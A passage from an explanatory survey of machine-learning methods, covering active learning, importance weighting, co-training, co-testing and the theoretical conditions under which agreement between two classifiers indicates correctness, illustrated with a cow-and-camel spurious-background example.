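The coefficient θ is 100 if h\* is the hypothesis that always returns "negative", because each of the other 100 hypotheses differs from it on only 1 per cent of inputs, but together those differences cover every input. The cow and camel problem would be similar if there were 100 backgrounds and the label might reverse on any one of them.

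Noise imposes a separate limit. Balcan and colleagues cite a result by Matti Kääriäinen that any active learner needs at least on the order of η²/ε² labels in the worst case. Suppose a fifth of the pictures are so blurred that people label them almost at random, with a slight lean towards "cow". Each rule in the class gives one answer for all the blurred pictures, and even the better answer is wrong on almost half of them, so η is about 0.1.

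If the blurred pictures are labelled "cow" with probability ½ + γ, choosing the worse answer adds 0.2 × 2γ = 0.4γ to the error. For ε = 0.01, the learner has to detect a bias of γ = 0.025, which takes on the order of 1/γ² = 1,600 labels. Choosing pictures cleverly does not help, because all the blurred pictures are equally uninformative.

If η stays fixed, reducing ε tenfold raises Kääriäinen's limit a hundredfold, ignoring constants. Random labelling needs about η/ε² labels, so queries can still reduce the number of labels by a factor of up to about 1/η, which is ten here. The exponential saving lasts only until ε approaches η, which is why the result for thresholds requires a low noise rate.

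The kind of noise matters as well as its amount. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) shows that an exponential reduction in the number of labels needed still holds under the Massart condition, which requires one label to be clearly more likely than the other for every input. Random mislabelling of 10 per cent of pictures meets this condition, but the blurred pictures do not.

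### Sampling bias

Labels chosen by disagreement are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them can be far from its accuracy on the whole stream. For example, a stream of 1,000 pictures might have 900 matched and 100 mismatched, and the learner might query every mismatched picture and a random tenth of the matched ones. The table shows how the background rule does on the resulting labels.

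| Pictures | In the stream | Chance of a query | Labels | Background rule correct | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Mismatched | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The rule is correct on 90 of the 190 labelled pictures, or 47 per cent, but on 90 per cent of the stream. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each label 1/p times, where p is the chance that the learner would query that input. The 90 correct answers then count as 900 and the 100 wrong ones still count as 100, which gives 90 per cent.

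The bias can also change which rule the learner prefers. Suppose a second rule is correct on all the mismatched pictures but on only 80 per cent of the matched ones. It scores 91 per cent on the labelled pictures and 82 per cent on the stream. A learner comparing raw scores on the labelled pictures would choose this rule, although the background rule is more accurate on the stream.

The correction requires p to be above zero for every input, and a small p gives the corrected estimate a high variance. If the learner queried one matched picture in 100, nine labels would stand for 900 pictures, and one labelling mistake would move the estimate by ten percentage points. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford turned the idea into a learning algorithm that controls this variance, which allowed them to prove limits on the number of labels.

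Importance weighting restores the proportions of the stream, which may differ from those in actual use. If half the pictures in actual use are mismatched, the background rule is right 50 per cent of the time and the second rule 90 per cent. The second rule would then be the better choice, as the raw scores indicated, but the weighted scores would have favoured the background rule. To correct for this difference too, the learner would have to know how common each kind of picture is in actual use.

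### A success in chemistry

Committees have worked well for interatomic potentials, models that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. The labels come from density functional theory, a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. In *Less is more*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018) trained a committee of five neural networks on different splits of their data. They ran a new calculation when the standard deviation of the five predicted energies, divided by the square root of the number of atoms, exceeded 0.23 kilocalories per mole.

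They had set this threshold on a test set with known energies. It selected 58 per cent of the structures in that set, including 98 per cent of those on which at least one network had an error above 1.5 on the same scale. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the committee's mean prediction was 7.4 kilocalories per mole on the selected structures and 1.5 on the rest. Disagreement was a good guide to error, but it also flagged many structures that the networks already predicted well.

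After 37 cycles, the training set had 5.5 million structures, a quarter of the 22 million used to train the team's earlier potential, ANI-1. On a benchmark of mostly larger molecules, the new potential's error was about a fifth of ANI-1's. An intermediate version trained on 1.8 million structures matched or beat ANI-1 on most measures.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the query rule, because Smith and colleagues did not train on a random sample of the same size from the same pool, and some of the later improvement followed the addition of new kinds of molecule. They also built their starting set by removing redundant structures from the ANI-1 data, a step that used energies they had already calculated. Still, the setting is close to the one assumed in the theory. The calculation gives the same answer every time, it works on very unusual structures, and simulations can supply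 as many unlabelled inputs as needed.

### Text and images

Human labels are less reliable, and the results are weaker. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, simulated queries on four text classification datasets, using a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network. They selected texts by one model's uncertainty, by disagreement within a committee of ten models trained on random resamples, or by disagreement between runs of one network with random units switched off. They measured accuracy after labelling 10 and 20 per cent of the available texts, averaged it over ten runs, and compared it with the accuracy from training on random samples of the same size.

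Querying beat random sampling in 60.9 per cent of cases where the same type of model chose the texts and learned from them. In the full results, the committee beat random sampling in 12 of 24 cases and single-model uncertainty did in 17 of 24. At least one of the methods beat random sampling in 75 per cent of the combinations, but a team has to choose a method before it has the labels needed to compare them.

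The results were worse when one type of model selected the texts and another type learned from them. Only 37.5 per cent of these cases beat random sampling. In the worst case, a convolutional network reached 65.2 per cent accuracy when trained on customer reviews selected by a committee of another network type, compared with 74.1 per cent when trained on random reviews. This matters because teams often keep using labelled data after replacing the model that helped collect them. The result is unsurprising in theory, because the learner chooses inputs whose labels will separate the hypotheses in one class, and the hypotheses in another class may disagree on different inputs.

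Lowell and colleagues found steadier gains in marking names in text, even after a change of model, but the gains were small, typically around one point or less on a 100-point scale.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. None of the methods reliably beat random selection, which they attributed to outliers in the data. A large number of possible answers was not the cause, since two of the datasets had only 20.

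To find the cause, they trained a model on all the data and tracked its confidence in each correct answer during training. Its confidence stayed low throughout on 25 to 30 per cent of the examples. These examples fell into groups, such as questions that require reading text in the image, or questions like "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. The selection methods chose them early and often. A model that cannot learn to read stays uncertain about questions that require reading, however many labels it receives, so the selection method keeps choosing more of them.

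Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hardest half of the examples, and the same methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing 10 or 25 per cent helped less. This is not a practical remedy, because finding the hard examples required all the labels, but it supports the explanation. A² would encounter the same examples, though it would stop requesting labels once they no longer changed its estimate of the best error by more than ε.

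These experiments used older models, but doubts remain in evaluations from 2026. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that querying can do no better than random selection, or even worse, when a project starts with few labels, chooses them in large batches, or the data change. It also cites differences of up to 13 per cent in how well random sampling performed across studies that used the same dataset and settings, so a gain of a few points over one random run is weak evidence that querying helps.

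Whether querying beats random sampling can depend on how accuracy is measured. In *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), on the design of a car window seal, 20,000 queried labels were enough for an R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.97, while random sampling needed 40,000. At its best point, with about 76,000 labels, the queried model had an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.974 for the best random sample. But its mean absolute error was higher, at 0.063 compared with 0.050. Since R² depends on squared errors, querying probably reduced the largest errors but made ordinary predictions slightly worse, as one would expect when labels are concentrated on difficult inputs.

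### Finding the intended task

Most of these studies measured label savings on ordinary test data. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, asked whether queries can settle which of two features the user meant. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, closely resembles the cow and camel example. It contains pictures of land birds and water birds edited onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures.

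Tamkin and colleagues started with 40 labels and added 320 more, five at a time, choosing the pictures on which a single network was least confident. The network had already learned from a large general image collection, a step called pretraining. Its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than when pictures were chosen at random, and about 25 points higher on mismatched pictures. It matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth as many labels. The advantage grew as the share of matched training pictures increased from 50 to 95 per cent.

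The gains were smaller elsewhere. Accuracy rose by two points on photographs where buildings tended to appear with people and trees without people, and by one point on product reviews by new reviewers. On tissue slides and satellite images, which look very different from the pictures used in pretraining, pretrained networks did no better, and sometimes worse, than choosing at random which examples to label.

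Networks without pretraining gained nothing or lost accuracy. On Waterbirds, such a network selected too many pictures with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed, whereas the pretrained ones selected both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes both features easy to separate. Their evidence is modest. A linear classifier correctly identified both bird and background from the network's internal features 40 per cent of the time with pretraining and 31 per cent without, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

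*Plex* (2022) also found a benefit from pretraining. Using a pretrained model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label reduced the number of labels needed by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the pretraining data. But the benefit may not carry over when a different model is trained on the chosen examples. In *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), a pretrained network chose the images, and a different network that had not been pretrained learned from them. For most sample sizes, using the pretrained network to choose the images made the results worse.

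The Waterbirds result shows that one network's uncertainty can reveal a spurious feature, despite the failure that Cohn and colleagues described. But the training data were not fully ambiguous. If the 40 starting pictures were drawn at random, about two would have been mismatched, enough to give the network some evidence against relying on the background alone. The starting data for the four cow and camel rules contain no such evidence. Tamkin and colleagues also note that a model can only request labels for pictures in the unlabelled pool, and in Waterbirds one in 20 of those was mismatched.

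## Co-training on web pages and the experiments that followed

Query by committee needs a person to label each example it selects, whereas co-training needs human labels only at the start. After that, two classifiers that receive different features label further examples for each other.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, developed co-training to classify web pages, for example to find every course home page at a university. They treated the words on a page and the words in links pointing to it from other pages as two views of the page. They assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page, given enough labelled examples.

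Suppose the aim is to find the home pages of faculty members. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to one. A classifier that uses only the text of links can label such pages, and a classifier that uses only the text of pages can then learn which words they have in common, perhaps "research interests". The page classifier can use those words to identify other faculty pages. Links to those pages may contain wording that is new to the link classifier, which can then learn from it.

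Blum and Mitchell point out that a method David Yarowsky published in 1995 has the same structure as co-training. It decides whether the word "plant" means a living thing or a factory. One view is the document containing the word, since the word usually keeps the same meaning throughout a document. The other is the words around it. If these words make the meaning of one occurrence clear, the method gives the other occurrences in the document the same label and uses the words around them as new training data.

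### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell used 1,051 hand-labelled pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. Course home pages made up 22 per cent of them. In each of five runs, they set aside 263 random pages as a test set and gave the algorithm labels for 12 of the rest, three of which were course home pages. They used the remaining 776 pages as unlabelled data.

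Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a method that counts how often each word occurs in each class and combines the evidence as if the words occurred independently. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw 75 unlabelled pages at random to form a pool.
2. Train one classifier on the words on the labelled pages and another on the words in the links to them.
3. Let each classifier label four pages from the pool: the one it most confidently labels a course home page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
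4. Add these pages and their new labels to the labelled set, which both classifiers use.
5. Refill the pool with eight random unlabelled pages and go back to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

The labelled set can therefore grow from 12 pages to 252, with the classifiers supplying 240 of the labels.

The small pool gave better results than letting the classifiers choose from all the unlabelled pages. Blum and Mitchell presume the small pool forced the classifiers to choose more representative pages. The ratio of one positive label to three negative ones roughly matches the share of course home pages in the data. In an extended version of the paper, Blum and Mitchell add that the algorithm's performance was sensitive to this ratio, so a user needs some idea of how common each class is.

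The table shows the average error on the test pages. A rule that never labels a page as a course home page would have an error of 22 per cent.

| Training | Page classifier | Link classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The combined classifier multiplies the two classifiers' probabilities for each class. If the page classifier gives a probability of 0.7 that a page is a course home page and the link classifier gives 0.8, the products are 0.56 for a course home page and 0.06 against. Dividing 0.56 by the sum of the products, 0.62, gives a combined probability of about 0.90.

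With co-training, the combined classifier made about 13 mistakes on the 263 test pages instead of 29. Most of this improvement came from the page classifier. The link classifier made about two fewer mistakes per test, and Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words for an accurate rule. Yet the link classifier, which was wrong on about one page in eight, apparently helped train the page classifier, which was wrong on only one in sixteen. This is possible if the link classifier's most confident labels were more accurate than its labels overall, and if its mistakes had little to do with the words on the page, so that the page classifier did not learn a consistent error from them.

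The experiment does not establish that explanation, because the page classifier also trained on its own confident labels, and Blum and Mitchell did not test a classifier that labelled pages only for itself. They used one dataset and looked for one kind of page, and wrote that further experiments were needed to determine what caused the improvement.

### Expectation-maximization and artificial views

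An older technique, expectation-maximization (EM), can use unlabelled data without separate views. A single classifier estimates the probability of each label for every unlabelled example, retrains on all the examples weighted by these probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000), Nigam and Ghani compared algorithms that use separate views with algorithms that do not. When the features of a text divided naturally into two independent sets, the algorithms that used this division did better. This suggests that separate views add a benefit beyond that of the unlabelled data.

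Co-EM combines co-training with expectation-maximization (EM). Each view's classifier assigns label probabilities to all the unlabelled examples, and the other view's classifier trains on them. Co-training keeps every label it adds, whereas co-EM recalculates all the labels in each round.

The difference mattered little on the course pages. In *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006), both methods used naive Bayes and reached close to 95 per cent accuracy with 12 labelled and 933 unlabelled pages. Neither improved significantly with more labelled pages, even with 180. Muslea and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Brefeld and Scheffer in which co-EM with a support vector machine reached 99 per cent from 12 labelled pages. The two views therefore contained enough information for a much better classifier than co-training had found.

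Most data do not come with two natural views. Nigam and Ghani found that co-training with an artificial split can still outperform methods that do not use views. Muslea and colleagues explain that the split divided the words arbitrarily into two subsets. They consider the approach well suited to text, which has many features, but unlikely to work on other problems.

Muslea, Minton and Knoblock had reported more favourable results earlier, in *Selective Sampling With Redundant Views* (2000). They divided the features of several small standard datasets in half and reported no loss of accuracy, except on a dataset that describes irises by four measurements. One half of the measurements gave 94 per cent accuracy and the other only 72 per cent, so they chose a different division, which gave 94 and 95 per cent. Finding out that a division is poor requires labelled examples, and co-training is meant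 to reduce the number needed.

Splitting photographs of cows and camels into views presents another difficulty. If each view contained a random half of the pixels, both would show parts of the animal and the background. Both classifiers could then learn to label the animal by its background, and they would agree on the wrong label for a cow on sand.

### Errors in self-assigned labels

By the end of Blum and Mitchell's procedure, the classifiers have added up to 240 labels of their own to the 12 that people supplied. If 5 per cent of the added labels were wrong, there would be as many wrong labels as human ones. The classifiers would then train on these mistakes and might repeat them. A larger collection of unlabelled data allows more rounds and therefore more mistakes.

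Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, addressed this problem with corrected co-training, in which a person corrects the labels the classifiers assign. According to Muslea and colleagues, the method was motivated by the observation that co-training's convergence depends crucially on the quality of these labels.

Correcting the classifiers' labels by hand can keep mistakes from accumulating, but co-training then saves less human effort. If the classifiers labelled 240 pages with an error rate of 5 per cent, someone would have to read all 240 to correct 12 labels.

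### Asking about disagreements

Co-testing, which Muslea and colleagues introduced in 2000, concentrates human effort on the examples where the two views conflict. It repeats three steps:

1. Train one classifier on each view of the labelled examples.
2. Apply both classifiers to the unlabelled examples and list those on which they disagree, called contention points.
3. Ask a person to label one contention point, add it to the labelled set, and go back to step 1.

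At each contention point, at least one classifier is wrong, so each answer corrects a mistake in at least one view. The two classifiers form a committee, but they differ because they receive different features, not because they were drawn at random from the version space.

Muslea and colleagues use an artificial example to show why this matters. Each input has 10,000 yes-or-no features, divided into two views. An input is positive if three particular features in the first view are true or, equivalently, if three particular features in the second view are false. An irrelevant feature in the first view is true for 99 per cent of inputs. The learner builds the most specific rule that fits the positive examples, so the rule includes every condition they all meet.

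A small training set will probably contain no input for which the irrelevant feature is false. Every member of an ordinary committee then rejects all such inputs, so the committee never queries one and the mistake remains. In co-testing, only the classifier for the first view can make this mistake, because the second does not receive the irrelevant feature. The two classifiers therefore disagree on exactly the inputs that would expose the error.

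If each view contains such a feature, co-testing still works unless the two rare values always occur together in the unlabelled data. Suppose one view is a photograph and the other is its caption, which mentions a pasture whenever the photograph shows grass. Both classifiers could learn the background rule from such data, and no contention points would reveal it.

The choice of contention point depends on how reliable the data and the classifiers are. Naive co-testing chooses one at random. Aggressive co-testing chooses one on which even the less confident classifier is very confident, so that its label will force a large correction. Conservative co-testing chooses one on which the two classifiers are about equally confident. Muslea and colleagues recommend the conservative method for noisy data.

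They illustrate the use of confidence with a department in which only faculty members earn more than $65,000 or have office numbers below 300. One classifier learns a salary threshold and the other an office threshold. A learner that used only salary and queried the person whose label was least certain would pick someone near its current threshold, and the answer would move the threshold only slightly. Co-testing queries someone far from both thresholds whom the two classifiers label differently. In the example, the classifiers agreed on everyone else after two such queries.

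### How well co-testing worked

The most detailed tests were on wrapper induction, which means learning rules that extract a particular item, such as a restaurant's name, from web pages with a common layout. One view is the text before the item, and its rules search forwards from the start of the page. The other view is the text after the item, and its rules search backwards from the end.

In their 2000 paper, Muslea and colleagues tested co-testing on the 10 tasks out of 206 where random examples had failed to produce perfect rules of all three types they tried. They started with one random example and made nine queries. Co-testing cut the error rate by about half, raising average accuracy on the three types of rule from between 81.4 and 84.4 per cent to between 90.7 and 93.2 per cent.

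In their 2006 article, Muslea and colleagues reported tests on 33 difficult tasks, with two random examples and up to 18 queries for each. Naive co-testing learned perfect rules on 28 tasks, aggressive co-testing on 30, and random selection on 7. Query by bagging, which trains its committee on random resamples of the labelled examples, succeeded on 12. It started at a disadvantage because resampling only two examples produces little variety.

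The aggressive version also had the advantage of a third view, which describes the item itself. The format of a telephone number, for instance, cannot alone distinguish a home number from a fax number, but it can show that the forward and backward rules have both extracted something implausible. The aggressive version learned a perfect rule from one query chosen with this help on 11 of the tasks, while the naive version needed only one query on four.

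On the course pages, co-training did better than co-testing with few human labels but worse with many. With 12 labels, co-training came close to 95 per cent accuracy, a level co-testing did not reach with fewer than 40. With more queries, co-testing reached 98 per cent, while co-training remained at about 95 per cent even with 180 human labels. Both used naive Bayes, so the classifier alone does not explain co-training's limit. Co-training's own labelling errors are a plausible cause, although the two methods also received different human labels.

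Muslea and colleagues used the conservative version on these pages because the link classifier was much less accurate than the page classifier. On many of the points where both classifiers were confident, the link classifier would have been wrong and unable to correct itself, since the links did not contain the necessary words. The same problem appeared in the three extraction tasks that aggressive co-testing failed to solve. One view was far weaker than the other, and most contention points were its mistakes. The better classifier learned nothing new from labels for these points, and the weaker one could not use them.

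Asking people for labels can also help a method that labels its own data. Muslea (2001) describes an algorithm that alternates co-testing with co-EM, tested on 60 text problems with controlled levels of correlation and incompatibility between the views. Given the same amount of labelled data, it clearly outperformed four methods that made no queries, probably because people supplied the labels of ambiguous examples, which co-EM would otherwise have had to estimate.

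### Animal and background as views

In the cow and camel example, one classifier receives only the animal and the other only the background. The source data contain 12 pictures, six of cows on grass and six of camels on sand. Each classifier estimates a label's probability by counting how often that label occurs with the feature it receives. All six cows are labeled "cow", so the animal classifier gives that label a probability of 1 when it receives a cow. The background classifier does the same when it receives grass, because all six pictures with grass are also labeled "cow".

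Now suppose that the background classifier labels 40 target pictures for the animal classifier, ten for each combination of animal and background. It labels the ten cows on grass correctly but labels the ten cows on sand "camel". The animal classifier's training data then contain these cows:

| Pictures | Labelled "cow" | Labelled "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| Source cows on grass | 6 | 0 |
| Target cows on grass | 10 | 0 |
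| Target cows on sand | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

Its confidence that a cow is a cow falls from 1 to 16/26, or about 0.62. With 400 target pictures it would fall to 106/206, or about 0.51, and more pictures would bring it closer to one half.

If the animal classifier labels the 40 pictures for the background classifier, the background classifier's confidence also falls to 0.62, because 16 of the 26 pictures with grass have the label "cow". These labels are all correct, but they produce the same numbers as the wrong labels. In Blum and Mitchell's algorithm, both classifiers add labels to one shared set. If each labelled a random half of every kind of target picture, the two classifiers would still be equally confident, at 21/26, or about 0.81.

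A person who saw the falling confidence could infer that at least one view was inadequate, because two sufficient views would have kept agreeing. Neither classifier's output is evidence that the other is at fault. Each still returns its original label, and they still disagree on half of the target data. For a cow on sand, the combined classifier multiplies 0.62 by 0.38 for both labels, so they tie exactly.

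One co-testing query breaks this tie. If a person labels a cow on sand "cow", the background classifier has made a mistake and the animal classifier has not. Muslea and colleagues' rule for this situation selects the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the queries. Here that is the animal classifier, which is right on all the target data. In 2022, 22 years after co-testing, Lee and colleagues described essentially the same query when they remarked that one labelled cow in the desert resolves the ambiguity. In co-testing, a person makes the classifiers differ by dividing the features between them, whereas DivDis trains them to differ.

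Query by committee needed two labels for this problem because it considered four rules. Co-testing needs only one because neither classifier can represent the "both" rule or the "either" rule, which depend on both the animal and the background. If the "either" rule were correct, co-testing would need a second query, about a camel on grass, to show that neither view was enough.

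## When agreement between two views is evidence of being right

Co-testing relies only on the fact that when two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Co-training also relies on their agreement, but agreement supports a label only if the data meet further conditions. Theorists proposed several versions of these conditions between 1998 and 2007, and some reappear in work on training strong models with labels from weak ones.

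### What disagreement proves

Let h₁ and h₂ be two classifiers and f the correct rule. Wherever h₁ and h₂ give different labels, at least one of them differs from f, so

P(h₁ ≠ h₂) ≤ P(h₁ ≠ f) + P(h₂ ≠ f).

If two classifiers disagree on a fraction d of inputs, their error rates add up to at least d, so the larger error rate is at least d/2. This follows from the triangle inequality, with the rate of disagreement as the distance between two rules.

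In the cow and camel example, a classifier that receives only the animal and one that receives only the background disagree on half of the target data, so at least one of them is wrong on a quarter of it or more. The background classifier is actually wrong on half and the animal classifier on none. Disagreement alone can't guarantee an error rate higher than a quarter, because the "both" rule and the "either" rule also disagree on half of the target data, and each is wrong on exactly a quarter. The inequality also doesn't identify which classifier is at fault, since the two would disagree just as often if the background determined the correct label.

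With only two labels, exactly one classifier is wrong wherever they disagree. If their errors are e₁ and e₂, the fraction of inputs on which both are wrong is

s = (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2.

Two classifiers that always agree have a disagreement rate d of 0, but their shared error rate s could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Their agreement is evidence that they are right only if we assume something that keeps s small.

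### Compatibility

The first of Blum and Mitchell's two assumptions is that the correct pair of rules, one for each view, is compatible with the distribution. This means that the two rules give the same label to every input that can occur, so either view is enough to determine the label. A learner can therefore discard any pair of rules that disagree on an observed input, even an unlabelled one.

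Blum and Mitchell represent the data as a graph. Each possible value of the first view is a point on the left, each possible value of the second is a point on the right, and a line joins two values that occur together. Compatible rules must give the same label to everything in a connected group, so each group needs only one human label.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible page texts and 1,000 possible link texts. Half of each belong to course home pages, and any page text can occur with any link text of the same class. A learner that memorizes page texts needs on the order of 1,000 labels. But a graph that joins each page text to the link texts it can occur with has only two connected groups, so two labels are enough, one from each. The learner doesn't need to see all 500,000 possible combinations to find these groups. About nine times in ten, 10,000 random unlabelled pages will be enough to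 connect all the texts within each group.

In the source data, the graph has lines from cow to grass and from camel to sand, and the animal rule and the background rule are compatible with it. The target data add lines from cow to sand and from camel to grass. These connect everything, so no compatible pair of rules fits the source labels, and unlabelled target pictures are enough to show that the assumption has failed. But this strict test is of little use on noisy data, because in the web example one mistaken link between a course page and another kind of page would also join the two groups.

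### A weak rule as a noisy labeller

The second assumption is that the views are independent given the label. Once someone knows that a page is a course home page, the words on it must provide no further information about the words in links to it. Blum and Mitchell considered this somewhat plausible, since different people usually write the page and the links.

Two views can be independent overall without being independent given the label. *COMS-4771 Spring 2008 Paper 3 Quiz* (2008), an exercise for students, gives an example. Each view takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and all nine combinations are equally likely, so the views are independent overall. The label is positive when exactly one view has the value 1, so among positive inputs, if the first view is 1, the second cannot be.

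Under the independence condition, a poor rule in one view can be used to train a good rule in the other. Suppose that 22 per cent of pages are course home pages and that 10 per cent of pages contain the word "handouts". Of the pages with this word, 60 per cent are course home pages. A rule that labels a page positive when it contains "handouts" finds 27 per cent of the course home pages and wrongly includes 5 per cent of the others. Its total error is 20 per cent, only slightly lower than the 22 per cent error from labelling every page negative.

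A second learner then trains on the links using these labels. Under independence, the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the wording of the links. A phrase that occurs only in links to course pages appears with a positive label about 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a phrase that occurs only in other links. With enough unlabelled pages, the learner can tell the two kinds of phrase apart.

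More generally, let α be the fraction of positive inputs that the weak rule labels negative, and β the fraction of negative inputs that it labels positive. If p is the share of positives, c the share of inputs that the rule labels positive, and q the share of those that are truly positive, then

α + β = 1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The labels are usable when this sum is below 1, since the rule then returns "positive" more often for positive inputs than for negative ones. Here the sum is 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.78. Blum and Mitchell prove that if the second view's rules can be learned from randomly mislabelled data, such a weak rule and unlabelled data are enough to reach any desired accuracy.

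If the learner only minimized its disagreement with the noisy labels, it could choose the wrong rule, because a rule that labels every link negative disagrees with them on 10 per cent of pages, while the correct rule disagrees on 20 per cent. In the proof, the learner instead minimizes the sum of two rates: how often the rule returns "positive" when the noisy label is negative, and how often it returns "negative" when the noisy label is positive. This sum is 0.58 for the correct rule and 1 for the all-negative rule. In the web-page experiment, the fixed ratio of positive to negative additions served a similar purpose.

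Blum and Mitchell also show that co-training can tolerate some failure of compatibility. Suppose the classes are equally common and a fraction m of pictures are mismatched, half of them cows on sand and half camels on grass. When one view's classifier labels examples for the other, the margin 1 − α − β is multiplied by 1 − 2m. At m = 0.5, as in the target data, the margin is zero, and the animal classifier's labels contain no information about the background.

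At m = 0.1, the margin is still 80 per cent of its original size, and the second classifier can learn the background rule very well through co-training, but that rule is still wrong on every mismatched picture. The theorem concerns how well a classifier learns the best rule for its own view, which may not be the correct rule.

### A bound on error from disagreement

These results do not let a team calculate an error from what it observes. In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, gave a bound that does. Their classifiers may return "no opinion" on some inputs. For each label i, let dᵢ be the rate at which h₁ returns something other than i, among unlabelled inputs that h₂ labels i and on which h₁ has an opinion. Let τᵢ be an allowance for sampling error. It grows with the number of bits needed to describe the two rules and shrinks as the sample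 grows. With high probability, for inputs whose correct label is i and on which h₁ has an opinion,

error of h₁ ≤ (dᵢ + τᵢ) / (1 − 2dᵢ − 2τᵢ),

provided the denominator is positive for every label. With a very large sample, 5 per cent disagreement limits the error to 5.6 per cent, and 20 per cent disagreement limits it to 33 per cent. At one third, the limit reaches 100 per cent and is useless.

The proof uses independence, which makes the correct label the only connection between the two classifiers. If they agree often, both must contain information about that label. Suppose there are two labels and no sampling error, and let r be the share of inputs labelled i by h₂ that truly belong to class i. Because of independence, h₁ is wrong on these inputs at its usual error rate for class i. The disagreement dᵢ is therefore at least r times that error rate, so the error rate is at most dᵢ/r.

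The last step is to show that r is not too small. Within the group, agreement minus disagreement is 1 − 2dᵢ. Inputs of class i contribute at most r to this difference. Inputs of the other class contribute at most zero, because h₁ returns i for at most half of them. So r is at least 1 − 2dᵢ, which gives the bound.

Two classifiers that always called cows "camel" and camels "cow" would agree perfectly, and unlabelled data could not reveal the mistake. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore prove the bound only up to a relabelling of the classes. A few human labels are then enough to determine which class is which.

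The theorem requires independence but not compatibility. Independence holds on the target data because the background is equally likely to be grass or sand whichever animal is present. The animal and background classifiers disagree half the time, so the denominator is zero and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

Agreement between two views is not good evidence of being right when the views share a spurious feature, as with a photograph and a caption that describes only its scenery. If both classifiers learned to label pictures by their background, they would agree on every target picture but be wrong on half of them. Anyone who assumed the views were independent would calculate an error of zero. The views are not independent given the label, because the photograph and the caption still match on scenery among pictures of cows. They are independent given the background, so their agreement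 is good evidence that both classifiers can identify the background.

In *Bootstrapping* (2002), Abney criticized the independence condition as extremely restrictive and typically violated in real data. For example, a programming course's home page probably contains the word "programming", and so do many links to it, which makes the page text and link text related even among course pages. Abney proposed a weaker condition, which requires only that combinations of the two views are not much rarer within a class than they would be if the views were independent.

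### Expansion

Even Abney's weaker condition is stronger than co-training needs. Balcan, Blum and Yang pointed out in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004) that one round of training is enough under either independence or Abney's condition. A classifier that is confident about even a small part of the positive class can train the other to recognize nearly all of it. These conditions therefore do not explain why co-training takes many rounds in practice.

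Their alternative considers only positive inputs. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of values on which the first and second classifiers are confident. The distribution is ε-expanding if, for every choice of these sets,

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)].

Each classifier can learn from the inputs on which only the other is confident. If there are none, co-training stops, even if most of the class remains unlabelled.

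Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that fall into clusters in each view. Each cluster in the first view occurs with only three clusters in the second, so most pairs never occur together, which violates Abney's condition. A label can still spread from one cluster to three in the other view, then to more clusters in the first, until it covers the class. This works if the connections leave no part of the class isolated or nearly isolated.

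They prove that co-training succeeds under expansion if the views are compatible and a classifier is never wrong when it is confident. The set of inputs on which both classifiers are confident grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 each round while it is smaller than the set on which neither is confident. Once more than half of the class is covered, the uncovered part at least halves every 8/ε rounds. With ε = 0.2, the first set grows by at least 10 per cent a round at first, and the uncovered part later at least halves every 40 rounds.

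Most learning algorithms are sometimes confidently wrong, so Balcan and colleagues also use a rough model, not a proof, to study what happens when a small share of connections leak into the wrong class. Let c be the fraction of positive inputs that the classifiers label positive, and o the fraction of negative inputs that they wrongly label positive. Leakage aside, c grows by εc(1 − c) in each round and o by εo(1 − o). With equally common classes, accuracy is (1 + c − o)/2, so it rises only while c grows faster than o. When c > o, this holds while c + o < 1, and after that more rounds reduce accuracy. Leakage makes accuracy peak sooner, but still at c + o = 1.

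The simulations used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, with the chance of a wrong connection set to 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. Accuracy rose and then fell, roughly as the model predicted. When accuracy peaked, the classifiers were labelling half of all inputs positive, which is the true share. If real data followed this model, a user could therefore stop in time, but only by knowing how common each class is. Otherwise the user would see nothing wrong, because the classifiers would keep labelling more inputs with confidence.

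*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) proves that each round of co-training reduces the expected error by a constant factor until the error reaches a minimum. The proof relies on the standard co-training assumptions, so it does not cover cases where a spurious feature appears in both views.

### Different learners instead of different views

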